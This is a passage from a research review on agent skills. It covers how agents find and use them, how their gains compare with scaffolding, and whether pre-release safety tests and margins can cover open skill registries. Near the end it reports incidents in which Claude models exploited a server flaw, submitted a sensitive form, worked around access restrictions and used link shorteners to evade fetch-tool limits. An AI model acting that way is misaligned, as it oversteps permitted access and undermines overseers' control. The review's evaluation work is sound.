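*SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the SkillsBench work with the same 34,000 skills, using Qwen3.5 in the OpenHands harness. The average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.352 without skills to between 0.409 and 0.442, depending on the search method. The gain was close to the 6.2 points that Qwen gained in Liu and colleagues' search when the right skills were in the collection. Plain keyword search scored 0.420. Yang and colleagues' own version of the rewriting method scored 0.442, the same as the better of their two main search systems, but running the 89 tasks once with rewriting cost $51.30, compared with $27.41 without skills. They ran each method only once,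 so small differences between methods mean little.

### Tasks that no skill fits

A registry may have nothing suitable for a task but still return results when an agent searches it. Quan and Liu (2026), in *EconSkills*, tested this in September 2026 with 360 tasks that involved finding a figure on a live official website, such as a central bank's exchange rate for a given day. They made 50 skills from successful runs, replacing details such as the date and currency with placeholders.

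When Quan and Liu supplied the matching skill for 100 new variants of the original tasks, success rose from 41.0% to 49.3%. They then ran all 360 tasks without telling the agent which skill matched:

| Skills in the prompt | Tasks with a matching skill (150) | Tasks without one (210) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| Five retrieved | 48.0% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| Five random | 41.3% | 12.4% | 24.4% |
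| All 50 | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.4% |

The five retrieved skills left overall success unchanged. They seem to have helped a little where a match existed and hurt a little where none did, but the differences are only six tasks in one direction and five in the other, with one run per task. In a further test, Quan and Liu gave the agent only the closest skill and told it to ignore the skill if it didn't suit the page. Success on the 210 tasks without a match still fell from 16.7% to 11.4%, which supports the idea that a poor match does harm. In some runs, a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after it had stopped making progress.

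The sharp drop to 11.4% is a reason not to put every skill's full text in the prompt. Ordinary harnesses avoid this by listing only names and descriptions. The agent also ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model that may be unusually affected by irrelevant text.

### Why agents leave good skills unopened

Short descriptions don't solve the selection problem either. *Skill-Use* (August 2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 installed skills in Claude Code. Most of the decline came between one skill and ten, and in most of the failures the agent opened no skill at all. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (October 2026) found the same pattern in larger libraries. As the library grew, agents loaded fewer skills or none, but rarely loaded a wrong one instead. When the researchers hid only the irrelevant descriptions, loading largely recovered. Choosing a small set before the task started also helped, but could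 leave out a skill the agent needed later.

Some newer models have the same weakness. *SkillCoach* (2026) tested models including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and distractors lowered most agents' performance even though the right skills were still available. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of skill evaluations, describes a larger drop. In a study of 38 combinations of task and model, expanding the library to 202 skills cut the pass rate by 21 points. The drop would probably be smaller with a typical library, because the study included only cases where every supplied skill had helped.

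In another August study, *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues gave agents pools of 5 to 100 skills that always included the right ones. From the smallest pools to the largest, the share of used skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate barely changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents tended to open too many skills rather than too few, and a related skill sometimes worked nearly as well as the intended one. The experiment compared pools only with each other, so it doesn't show how much the skills helped at any pool size.

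Jiang and colleagues also examined what skills do for an agent once it opens them, using a language model to judge 528 sets of matched runs. In 65.7% of the runs with skills, the skill mainly contributed a reliable procedure, such as which setup steps to take and what to check. It supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. The researchers had made these skills from records of agents' earlier runs on the tasks, so it isn't surprising that they held few new facts. A third-party skill might contain more. In 10.0% of the runs with skills, the agent ignored the guidance or applied it where it didn't belong.

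### A relevant skill may not be a useful one

Cheng and colleagues' October study isolates the choice between skills on the same subject. In their marketplace test, they tried the five most relevant of 37,596 skills, one at a time, on each of 23 tasks. They told the agent to use each skill, so it was unlikely to leave one unopened. In 16 of 69 combinations of task and agent, the top-ranked skill did worse than at least one of the other four.

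One task was to clean up laboratory measurements in mixed units. The top-ranked skill converted medical units, but it required the original unit as input, which the agent had to work out. The second-ranked skill covered more of the task, including incomplete records and implausible values.

Cheng and colleagues then had a language model list the operations each task required and score how well each skill supported them. Picking the skill with the highest score, instead of the top-ranked one, raised the pass rate by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash and by about 6 for Qwen3.5-27B. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because each model gained only three or four successes in 69 runs, on the same tasks that had led the researchers to try the method.

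### Why SkillsBench found no discovery problem

The agents in SkillsBench didn't have to search for skills. Each task came with one to seven skills of its own, in a folder that the harness listed for the agent, and a run counted as a discovery if the agent opened any of them. Li and colleagues' conclusion that "skill discovery is usually not the bottleneck" therefore conflicts less with most of these results than it appears to. In Liu and colleagues' runs with the right skills supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 opened at least one of them 62% of the time and all of them only 49% of the time. An agent with a short list of suitable skills will usually open one, but it is much less likely to find and open the right skill among thousands.

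But the lists in SkillsBench weren't always short. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, report that in 155 of 184 sampled runs with skills in the OpenHands harness, the prompt also listed 48 skills built into the harness. For three models tested both in OpenHands and in their makers' own harnesses, skills added an average of 15.3 points in OpenHands and 20.9 in the others. The longer list may partly explain the smaller gain in OpenHands, but the harnesses differ in many other ways.

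Zhang and Long's audit also suggests that part of the loss in Liu and colleagues' table reflects incomplete task descriptions rather than a loss of real help. In three tasks, the supplied skill contained a requirement or definition that the description omitted. One task requires the distance from an earthquake to a plate boundary. The test accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own, and only one of three standard ways to calculate the distance passed. Only the skill specifies that method, and someone else writing a general earthquake skill would have no reason to choose it. Leaving out the three tasks lowered the average gain in Zhang and Long's data from 18.7 to 16.1 points, so the effect is modest.

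### What newer models might change

Nearly all of these results come from models older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Liu and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest models in the other studies include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Better models may judge skill descriptions more accurately and make better use of skills that only partly fit the task. They may also start with more knowledge, or be confident enough to leave a useful skill unopened, as Claude often did.

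In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan 20,400 runs with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to measure how often agents open a relevant skill in pools of up to 140 skills. They point out that small failure rates compound when a job needs several skills. If an agent opens each of four skills independently with a probability of 0.6, it opens all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

The most direct comparison of supplied and self-selected skills on the newest models will be *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The planned benchmark covers 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, each run in four harnesses. Every task has three conditions: no skill, a skill selected by a person, and a library from which the agent chooses. The difference in performance between the last two will measure how much is lost when the agent chooses for itself. The November 2026 paper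 describes the design, with results to follow.

The comparison will cover 11 models, but the benchmark has only four tasks so far, all in biology and materials science, so the answer will depend heavily on the tasks. The library is installed in advance, so the comparison will measure how well agents choose among installed skills without having to search an open registry.

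## Whether skills raise capability after release in the way scaffolding does

When an agent finds and installs a skill on its own, any capability it gains comes after the developer has tested the model. Scaffolding can also raise capability after testing, and researchers have had longer to measure its effect. If skills work in much the same way, those measurements can help predict how much an agent might improve after release.

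A language model on its own can't run a program, keep notes or see whether its answer worked. Scaffolding adds these abilities, so performance can rise while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. The basic scaffold, ReAct, is the plain agent loop. Other scaffolds add steps, such as Reflexion, which shows the model its last attempt and the outcome, prompts it to consider how it could have done better, and puts its reflections in the prompt for the next attempt.

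In a 2026 analysis, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues define scaffolding broadly, counting skill documents as part of it along with tools, memory and prompts. But most studies of scaffolding compare harnesses or ways of organising the agent's loop, so their results may not apply to skills.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The argument that cheap additions can make a finished model much more capable goes back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed scaffolds, tools, prompting methods, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for a short round of extra training. Researchers had tested these on different benchmarks, and five points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than five points on a coding test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into training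 compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the training compute of the model that receives the addition, and C′ is the training compute that a model without the addition would need to reach the same score.

One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that has a model write several versions of a program, test them, reflect on the failures and continue from the most promising one. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Common estimates put training compute at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so

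compute-equivalent gain > (2 × 10²⁵) / (2 × 10²⁴) = 10.

The result is a lower bound because GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 instead of just matching it. However, LATS used about 80 times as much compute as asking for a single answer, because it tried five options at each of up to eight steps and called the model twice for each option.

Gains also varied by task. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a translation system, beat GPT-3 on mathematics and factual questions, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. The translation system barely improved Toolformer's translations. The compute-equivalent gain therefore ranged from 1 (no gain) to more than 20.

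Most of the additions in the review had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues don't put much confidence in the individual estimates, because they ran no experiments of their own and the researchers whose papers they relied on may have chosen flattering benchmarks. They found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, produced much smaller gains with newer models.

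The measure also can't be applied to many agents. A bare model can't browse the web no matter how much it is trained, so no value of C′ would match an agent that can. The measure is easier to apply to skills, because an agent can usually attempt a task without them. In SkillsBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with skills roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 without them. If the two models differed only in training compute, the ratio of their compute would give a rough compute-equivalent gain for those skills. But they differ in other ways too, so the estimate would be unreliable even with good compute figures.

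Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should treat a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound and leave a safety buffer above it. They also pointed out that many more people can afford to improve a finished model than to train one. Even more people can write a skill, because doing so requires no training compute.

### How much scaffolding adds to newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the best outside scaffolds with a simple ReAct agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. In late 2024 the best scaffolds increased the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since shown signs of closing. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, couldn't tell whether scaffolding had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders needed time to catch up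 with new models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found smaller but still substantial differences on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. According to its *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Because Epoch changed all three together, the scaffold's share of that rise is unknown.

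METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear gain from using a commercial harness instead of METR's own scaffolds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It repeatedly resampled its results to check whether differences might be due to chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. Claude Code and Codex were at some disadvantage because their makers designed them for work with a user present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond.

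These results are compatible if the loop and a few basic tools provide most of the benefit. METR's simple scaffolds already had both. *Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the similar example of mini-SWE-agent, which offers a model little beyond a command line and reached about 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

The choice of scaffold made a larger difference on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds and published the hypotheses before collecting the data. One scaffold was ReAct, and another had a planner, an actor to carry out each step and a rater to review progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then followed it. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

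| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, faulty runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The faulty runs came from a software error that affected only the Claude models, mostly in the two scaffolds with planning. If those runs are left out, Opus 4.7's scores on the harder questions range from 56% to 84%, the widest range in the study. Counting them as wrong halves that range.

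The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct used a full web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus improved by a similar amount with both planning scaffolds, so the tools they shared may explain much of the improvement. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning. A model that reasons before it acts may do some of the planning itself, which would leave less for a scaffold to add.

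Scaffolding can also lower costs, which accuracy scores don't measure. Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds on eight public benchmarks and found that a specialised scaffold sometimes matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that progress in AI usually cuts prices tenfold a year, so the largest savings were equivalent to about two years of progress. All their comparisons used the same general scaffold as the baseline, and a better one would have made the savings smaller.

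### The same addition can help one model and hurt another

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models that developers had trained further on records of coding agents. Most of those records came from a single harness, OpenHands. One model, from the company Nebius, solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Nebius's starting model solved 25.2% and 14.0%, so the extra training added 24.5 points in the familiar harness and 6.4 in the other.

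Another model fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, mainly because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of the model's tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues stress that models without the extra training varied less between harnesses. Those models did vary less in percentage points, but one still fell from 29.0% to 8.0%, a larger proportional loss than the Nebius model's.

In the same study, Thangarajah and colleagues also tested something closer to a skill. They kept the model and harness fixed and gave the model repair plans, some of which stronger models had written. They report that better plans could improve results by more than a change of harness had reduced them. Text from outside can therefore matter as much as the harness. But each plan was for one software problem, so it probably fitted its task better than a general skill would.

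Scaffolding can also change how safely a model behaves. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, and two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point.

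The third scaffold split each question among several copies of the model and lowered the average score by 7.3 points. Gringras traced much of this drop to a change in the test. Most copies never saw the multiple-choice options, because the scaffold usually removed them before passing on the question. The effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These are safety scores, so they don't show what either model could do with a scaffold, but they do suggest that testers can't assume a model will behave the same when someone adds to it.

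The exam-scheduling task in Cheng and colleagues' study showed that a skill's effect also depends on the model. A skill's average gain, like a scaffold's, is therefore a poor guide to how it will affect a new model.

### Skills and scaffolding compared

The table compares skills with the harnesses and workflows that most scaffolding studies test.

| | Harnesses and workflows | Skills |
|---|---|---|
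| Who makes them | Mostly AI developers, software companies and researchers | Anyone who can write a text file, and models themselves |
| How many exist | No full count; one study compared 33 | About 1.5 million listings on skills.sh, including duplicates |
| How fast they appear | Existing ones change often | Listings on skills.sh rose from about 90,000 in May 2026 to 1.5 million in September, though the site may have changed what it counts |
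| What they help with | Usually all of the agent's work, sometimes one type of task | Usually one type of task |
| When they take effect | Throughout a run | Only if the agent loads them |
| Whether the model's developer can see them | Fully if it makes the harness, otherwise only in part | The text if the developer hosts the model, but not always the scripts |
| Whether the agent can add them unaided | Rarely | Yes, if its permissions allow it |

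The figure of 33 comes from a study that Starace cites. Harnesses also keep changing after an engineer chooses one. Thangarajah and colleagues mainly used version 2.0.76 of Claude Code, while *ShellBench* (2026), a comparison of twelve models in five harnesses, used version 2.1.292 in November 2026. An agent's harness may therefore be quite different a few months after the developer tested the model, even if nobody has installed a skill.

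When a developer hosts its own model, the text of any skill the model loads passes through the developer's servers with the rest of the context. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers could monitor this traffic for risky additions. But an agent can run a skill's script without reading it, so the script may never leave the user's computer. If the model's weights are public and someone else runs it, the developer sees neither the text nor the script.

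The last row is not entirely clear-cut, because OpenCode already lets an agent extend its own harness. In most products, though, adding a skill is still much easier for an agent than changing the harness.

### Where the analogy is weaker

Skills and scaffolding can both be added after a model is tested, and both can change its results without changing its weights. Scaffolding controls what happens at each step, so it can block an answer until a test has run. A skill can only instruct the model to run the test, and the model may ignore that instruction.

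In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), Claude Code had to choose 10,000 examples from a collection of 665,000 for training another model. Light guidance made the agent consider more approaches but didn't improve its best result. A required procedure changed what the agent tried and produced the best result in the study. This was a single narrow task, but the difference between light guidance and a required procedure is likely to matter elsewhere too.

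*Harness Engineering* describes a similar pattern in a coding harness that another team had improved automatically. New tools added 3.3 points, code that managed the agent's steps added 2.2 and long-term memory added 5.6, but the new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. A text-only skill may be more like the prompt, and one with working scripts may be more like the tools. The comparison isn't exact, because a system prompt applies to every task and a skill should load only when it is relevant.

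Skills also help with fewer tasks than scaffolds do. Suppose a skill raises the success rate by 50 points on one task in a hundred and does nothing for the rest. On a benchmark of all hundred, it adds half a point, which would be easy to mistake for noise, even though the full 50 points matter to someone who cares about that one task. A better harness is more likely to affect many tasks, so a general benchmark is more likely to show its effect. The difference is one of degree, because scaffolds can be narrow too. Gundlach and colleagues mostly studied scaffolds that researchers had built for a single benchmark.

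Once an agent has a working loop and basic tools, the right skill could plausibly help it more than a better harness would. The SkillsBench agents already had a modern harness when they attempted the tasks without skills, so their gains from skills came on top of ordinary scaffolding. METR, by contrast, found no clear gain from replacing a simple scaffold with a more elaborate one. The comparison is limited because the tasks were different and people had chosen the SkillsBench skills.

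### Whether stronger models need less help

Some evidence suggests that scaffolding matters less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Part of the narrowing is unavoidable, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has less room to improve. That doesn't explain all of it, though, because Sonnet failed about 30% fewer problems with its best scaffold than with its worst, compared with about 16% fewer for the two Opus models.

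Other results are less consistent. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between harnesses in how often they earned most of the credit for a task (a correlation of −0.73), but strength hardly correlated with variation in how often they earned full credit (+0.16). On GAIA, the strongest Claude model varied least between scaffolds on the easier questions and most on the harder ones.

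The benefit of scaffolding seems to move to harder tasks as models improve. A strong model doesn't need a planner for an easy question, but it may still lose track of a long task. If so, testers who use only tasks that a model nearly always passes will underestimate how much scaffolding can help.

Supplied procedures also still help fairly recent models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a set of procedures for organising its work. The model had the information and tools to devise such procedures itself, but it did better when researchers supplied them, though it used more tokens. The paper suggests that stronger models may eventually write their own. Gundlach and colleagues also consider that possibility, but expect scaffolding to remain at least as important as it is now.

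The weakest model in SkillsBench gained least from skills, but in NVIDIA's study skills helped a stronger model less. A model may therefore gain most when it is good enough to follow a skill but not yet good enough to do the task without one, and the level of ability where this happens will differ from task to task.

Better models will probably need less advice about general procedure, but they will still lack facts that weren't in their training data. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the information an agent received about a task affected its score more than the choice of model did on all four tasks tested. About 54% of the variation in scores was random difference between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Skills that supply missing information could remain useful long after strong models stop needing help with planning.

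## Whether a test before release can cover an open toolset

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone has written most of the skills it will use. Their safety policies already account for some later improvements, but skills are harder to account for because there are so many of them.

### From threshold to decision

An assessment starts with a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic includes the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical or biological weapons. After testing with elicitation, the developer adds its safety margin to the best result. The model can go out with its existing safeguards if

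best measured performance + margin < threshold.

Otherwise the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or wait. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

Nobody can calculate exactly whether a model meets a capability threshold, because the thresholds are descriptions and the test results are numbers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows how the decision also depends on judgement. On 6 August, after a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. By 1 September it had run more tests and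 decided that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard that suits cases where testers don't know which tools the model will have. But a threshold that depends on "the right tools" requires someone to decide which tools those are, and the answer can change whenever a third party publishes a new skill.

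### What the policies require

Anthropic used to call for a new comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a category that could include new tools and scaffolding. The 2023 policy that contained this rule also set a sixfold buffer, meaning a model should stay below the threshold even if Anthropic scaled it up considerably.

Neither number worked well. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes a review of the first year, published in October 2024. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic relied on rough predictions because its techniques couldn't give confident ones. The company extended the interval to six months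 to give teams time for better tests, and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of later progress.

In the May 2025 version, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Skills are widely accessible, but a steady supply of new ones is hardly surprising, so under that wording testers should arguably have accounted for them in advance.

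Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the six-month rule. The current version doesn't specify which tools or scaffolding testers must use. It requires Risk Reports every three to six months, and a separate analysis between them if Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A powerful new skill for an old model doesn't meet either condition.

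The delay could be longer than the interval between reports, because each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If a skill appears the day after that date and the next report comes out six months after the last one, about seven months can pass before a report has to cover it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework, as ailabwatch summarises it, combines "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, with less frequent and more rigorous "Deep Dives". For skills, the lighter tests could screen many of them, and the rigorous ones could examine the few that look worrying. Google's main trigger for another full assessment is a new version of the model, as an earlier section explained.

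The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security that developers of the most capable models can sign. Signatories agree to test a model with scaffolding and tool access that match its expected use, and to draw out its capabilities at least as skillfully as people who might misuse it could. Their safety margins must allow for improvements after the assessment.

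Signatories must also update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined the argument for its safety, and the code lists access to additional tools as an example. A new public skill could therefore prompt an update, but only if it materially changed the model's abilities and the developer found out. Reports on a company's most capable models also need updating at least every six months, with some exceptions.

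### When a skill changes the answer

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 40% pass rate on a group of cybersecurity tasks. In SkillsBench, agents passed 29.5% of the cybersecurity tasks without skills and 48.4% with them, so they would exceed the threshold only if the developer tested them with skills.

Adding a margin to the result without skills might prevent the mistake. A 5-point margin brings the result to 34.5%, and the model still passes as safe. A 12-point margin brings it to 41.5%, so the developer strengthens its safeguards. That is the right decision, but partly by luck, because the margin is smaller than the 18.9 points the skills add. With the same margin, a model that scored 25% without skills would pass as safe at 37%, even though the same gain would take it to 43.9%. To work from any starting score, the margin has to be at least as large as the gain.

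The agent might not find the skills. In Liu and colleagues' search experiment, three models kept between 30% and 68% of the gain they had made when the skills were supplied. At those proportions, the pass rates here would be 35.2% and 42.4%, the first below the threshold and the second above it. The agents would reach the threshold if they kept about 56% of the gain (10.5 / 18.9).

This discount makes sense when assessing what an agent will do by itself, but much less when assessing deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a dangerous agent can search for skills, try several and install the best one by hand. An assessment of misuse should therefore assume nearly the full gain.

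The example shows how a conclusion can flip, but it doesn't measure a real danger, since the whole gain came from two defensive tasks.

Widening the margin is the least work for testers. Users are affected most, because a wider margin puts strict safeguards on some models that don't need them, which can mean refused requests and later releases. Choosing the size of the margin is harder. Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer because, according to the policy's list of changes, the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough for confident predictions about how large a buffer should be. Setting a margin for skills would require predicting how good the best skills made by thousands of strangers will be, which seems no easier.

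### Why random sampling finds so little

Testers could instead measure the gain by trying skills from a registry. Suppose that one skill in 10,000 gives a large dangerous gain, and that the testers draw 1,000 at random. Each draw has a 0.9999 chance of missing, so the chance that they all miss is

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

About nine times in ten, the testers would find no dangerous skills and might conclude that the registry was harmless. At the same rate of one dangerous skill in 10,000, a registry with 1.5 million distinct skills would contain about 150 dangerous ones.

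The testers would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Yang and colleagues paid about $27 to run an open model once through 89 tasks. At that price, testing 30,000 skills would cost around $820,000, and a frontier model would probably cost more. One run per skill would also give very noisy results. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 1,500 useless skills would appear to have an effect.

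A targeted search needs far fewer draws. Suppose the testers draw only from the 1% of skills whose text concerns a dangerous subject, and this selection includes all the dangerous skills. The rate of dangerous skills rises to one in 100, and about 300 draws are enough for the same 95% chance. If the selection misses half of the dangerous skills, the rate is one in 200 and the testers need about 600 draws, which is still manageable.

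The selection has to use each skill's full text, not just its description. Even then, it will miss skills that become dangerous only in combination. Testing every pair among 300 skills would take 44,850 tests, so testers would need some idea of which pairs might be dangerous.

### Testing with the best skills available

Once testers have found promising skills, they still have to find out how well a model can do with them. Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to this because they average over many tasks and usually give the agent no help when something incidental goes wrong. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend also using open-world evaluations, in which an agent works on one or a few long, realistic tasks, often with live services. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under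 test, and experts judge the work mainly by reading the record of what the agent did.

As a first trial, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which required forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review as well as programming. The agent succeeded but needed one avoidable intervention because it forgot where some login credentials were. The record also showed that it had invented a phone number for the review process, which a pass-or-fail score would have hidden. The run cost about $1,000, including only $25 for development. Nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

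This approach suits skills because it aims to find the best an agent can do under favourable conditions. Testers can choose the skills by hand, open any account a skill needs, and fix a broken installation instead of recording a failure. A user determined to misuse the model could do the same. For dangerous tasks, the testers would presumably use a harmless substitute or an isolated network.

Testing skills this way is expensive, which limits how many anyone can test. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a similar project, in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that one success is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed, and that human help can make the agent look more independent than it is. They recommend reporting success rates for a given amount of money or number of attempts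 where possible.

The best skill the testers found may also soon be out of date. A good result is still evidence that the agent can do the task, but a poor one applies only to the skills available at the time, so a developer should publish the list of skills and the test date with the score.

### Letting the agent search

Testers can also connect the agent to a registry and let it look for skills itself. This is closest to how people use agents like the one in Anomaly's demonstration, and it tests every step from recognising that a skill might help to following its instructions. It also exposes problems that testers miss when they choose the skills, such as an agent picking a malicious copy.

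Live results are hard to repeat, however. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the information available to an agent online grows over time, so results from the same test a year apart aren't comparable. The agent may also find the answer to the test task online, in which case its success is weak evidence that it can do similar tasks. If a new model scores higher than its predecessor, the cause could be the model, a new skill or a web page about the test.

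Live access is also dangerous in itself, as several incidents in 2026 showed. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an evaluation partner's faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

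Better configuration would have prevented those four incidents, but not another that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions in its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

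In October, the problem spread beyond cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
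- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier incidents. Even so, it cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). While the ban lasts, Anthropic can't test internally how an agent searches a live registry, although its customers' agents can still search one.

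A frozen copy of a registry, like the one Liu and colleagues used, avoids much of the danger and lets every model search the same skills. But the copy starts to go out of date immediately, and it can make skills look weaker than they are, because many need an account with an outside service and may do nothing useful offline. A script that downloads the rest of its code would also fail, so testers might never see what that code does.

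A compromise would be to let the agent read the live registry through a filter that blocks all other traffic. The filter would have to check where each request finally leads, because the link-shortening cases show that it can't rely on the model's cooperation or on the first address in a request. It would also have to stop skills' scripts from reaching other sites, so the test would still understate what skills that need outside services can do.

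### When to test again

A result with today's skills needs renewing, and a developer has to decide how often. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give a way to think about the interval. In their model, an agent's reliability drifts between tests, and each round of testing costs money but reduces uncertainty. When random error in the tests is small compared with the drift, the best interval is

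h* = √(2c / κq),

where c is the cost of a round of tests, κ is how much harm comes from acting on an outdated estimate, and q is the rate of drift. If q becomes four times larger, the best interval halves, from eight weeks to four, for example. If each round becomes four times more expensive, the interval doubles.

Zhang and Esposito applied the idea to an agent that conducts job interviews, using scores from 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed noticeably even between the updates its makers had logged. After about five weeks, the uncertainty had grown as large as the biggest change they saw at any update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts, and reliability in job interviews is very different from dangerous capability. But the estimate suggests three to six months may be a long time to rely on one test of a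 changing agent.

The model also assumes that drift is as likely to go down as up. But people write skills to make agents better, and a person seeking a dangerous ability can ignore skills that make the agent worse. The result of an old test of dangerous capability is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

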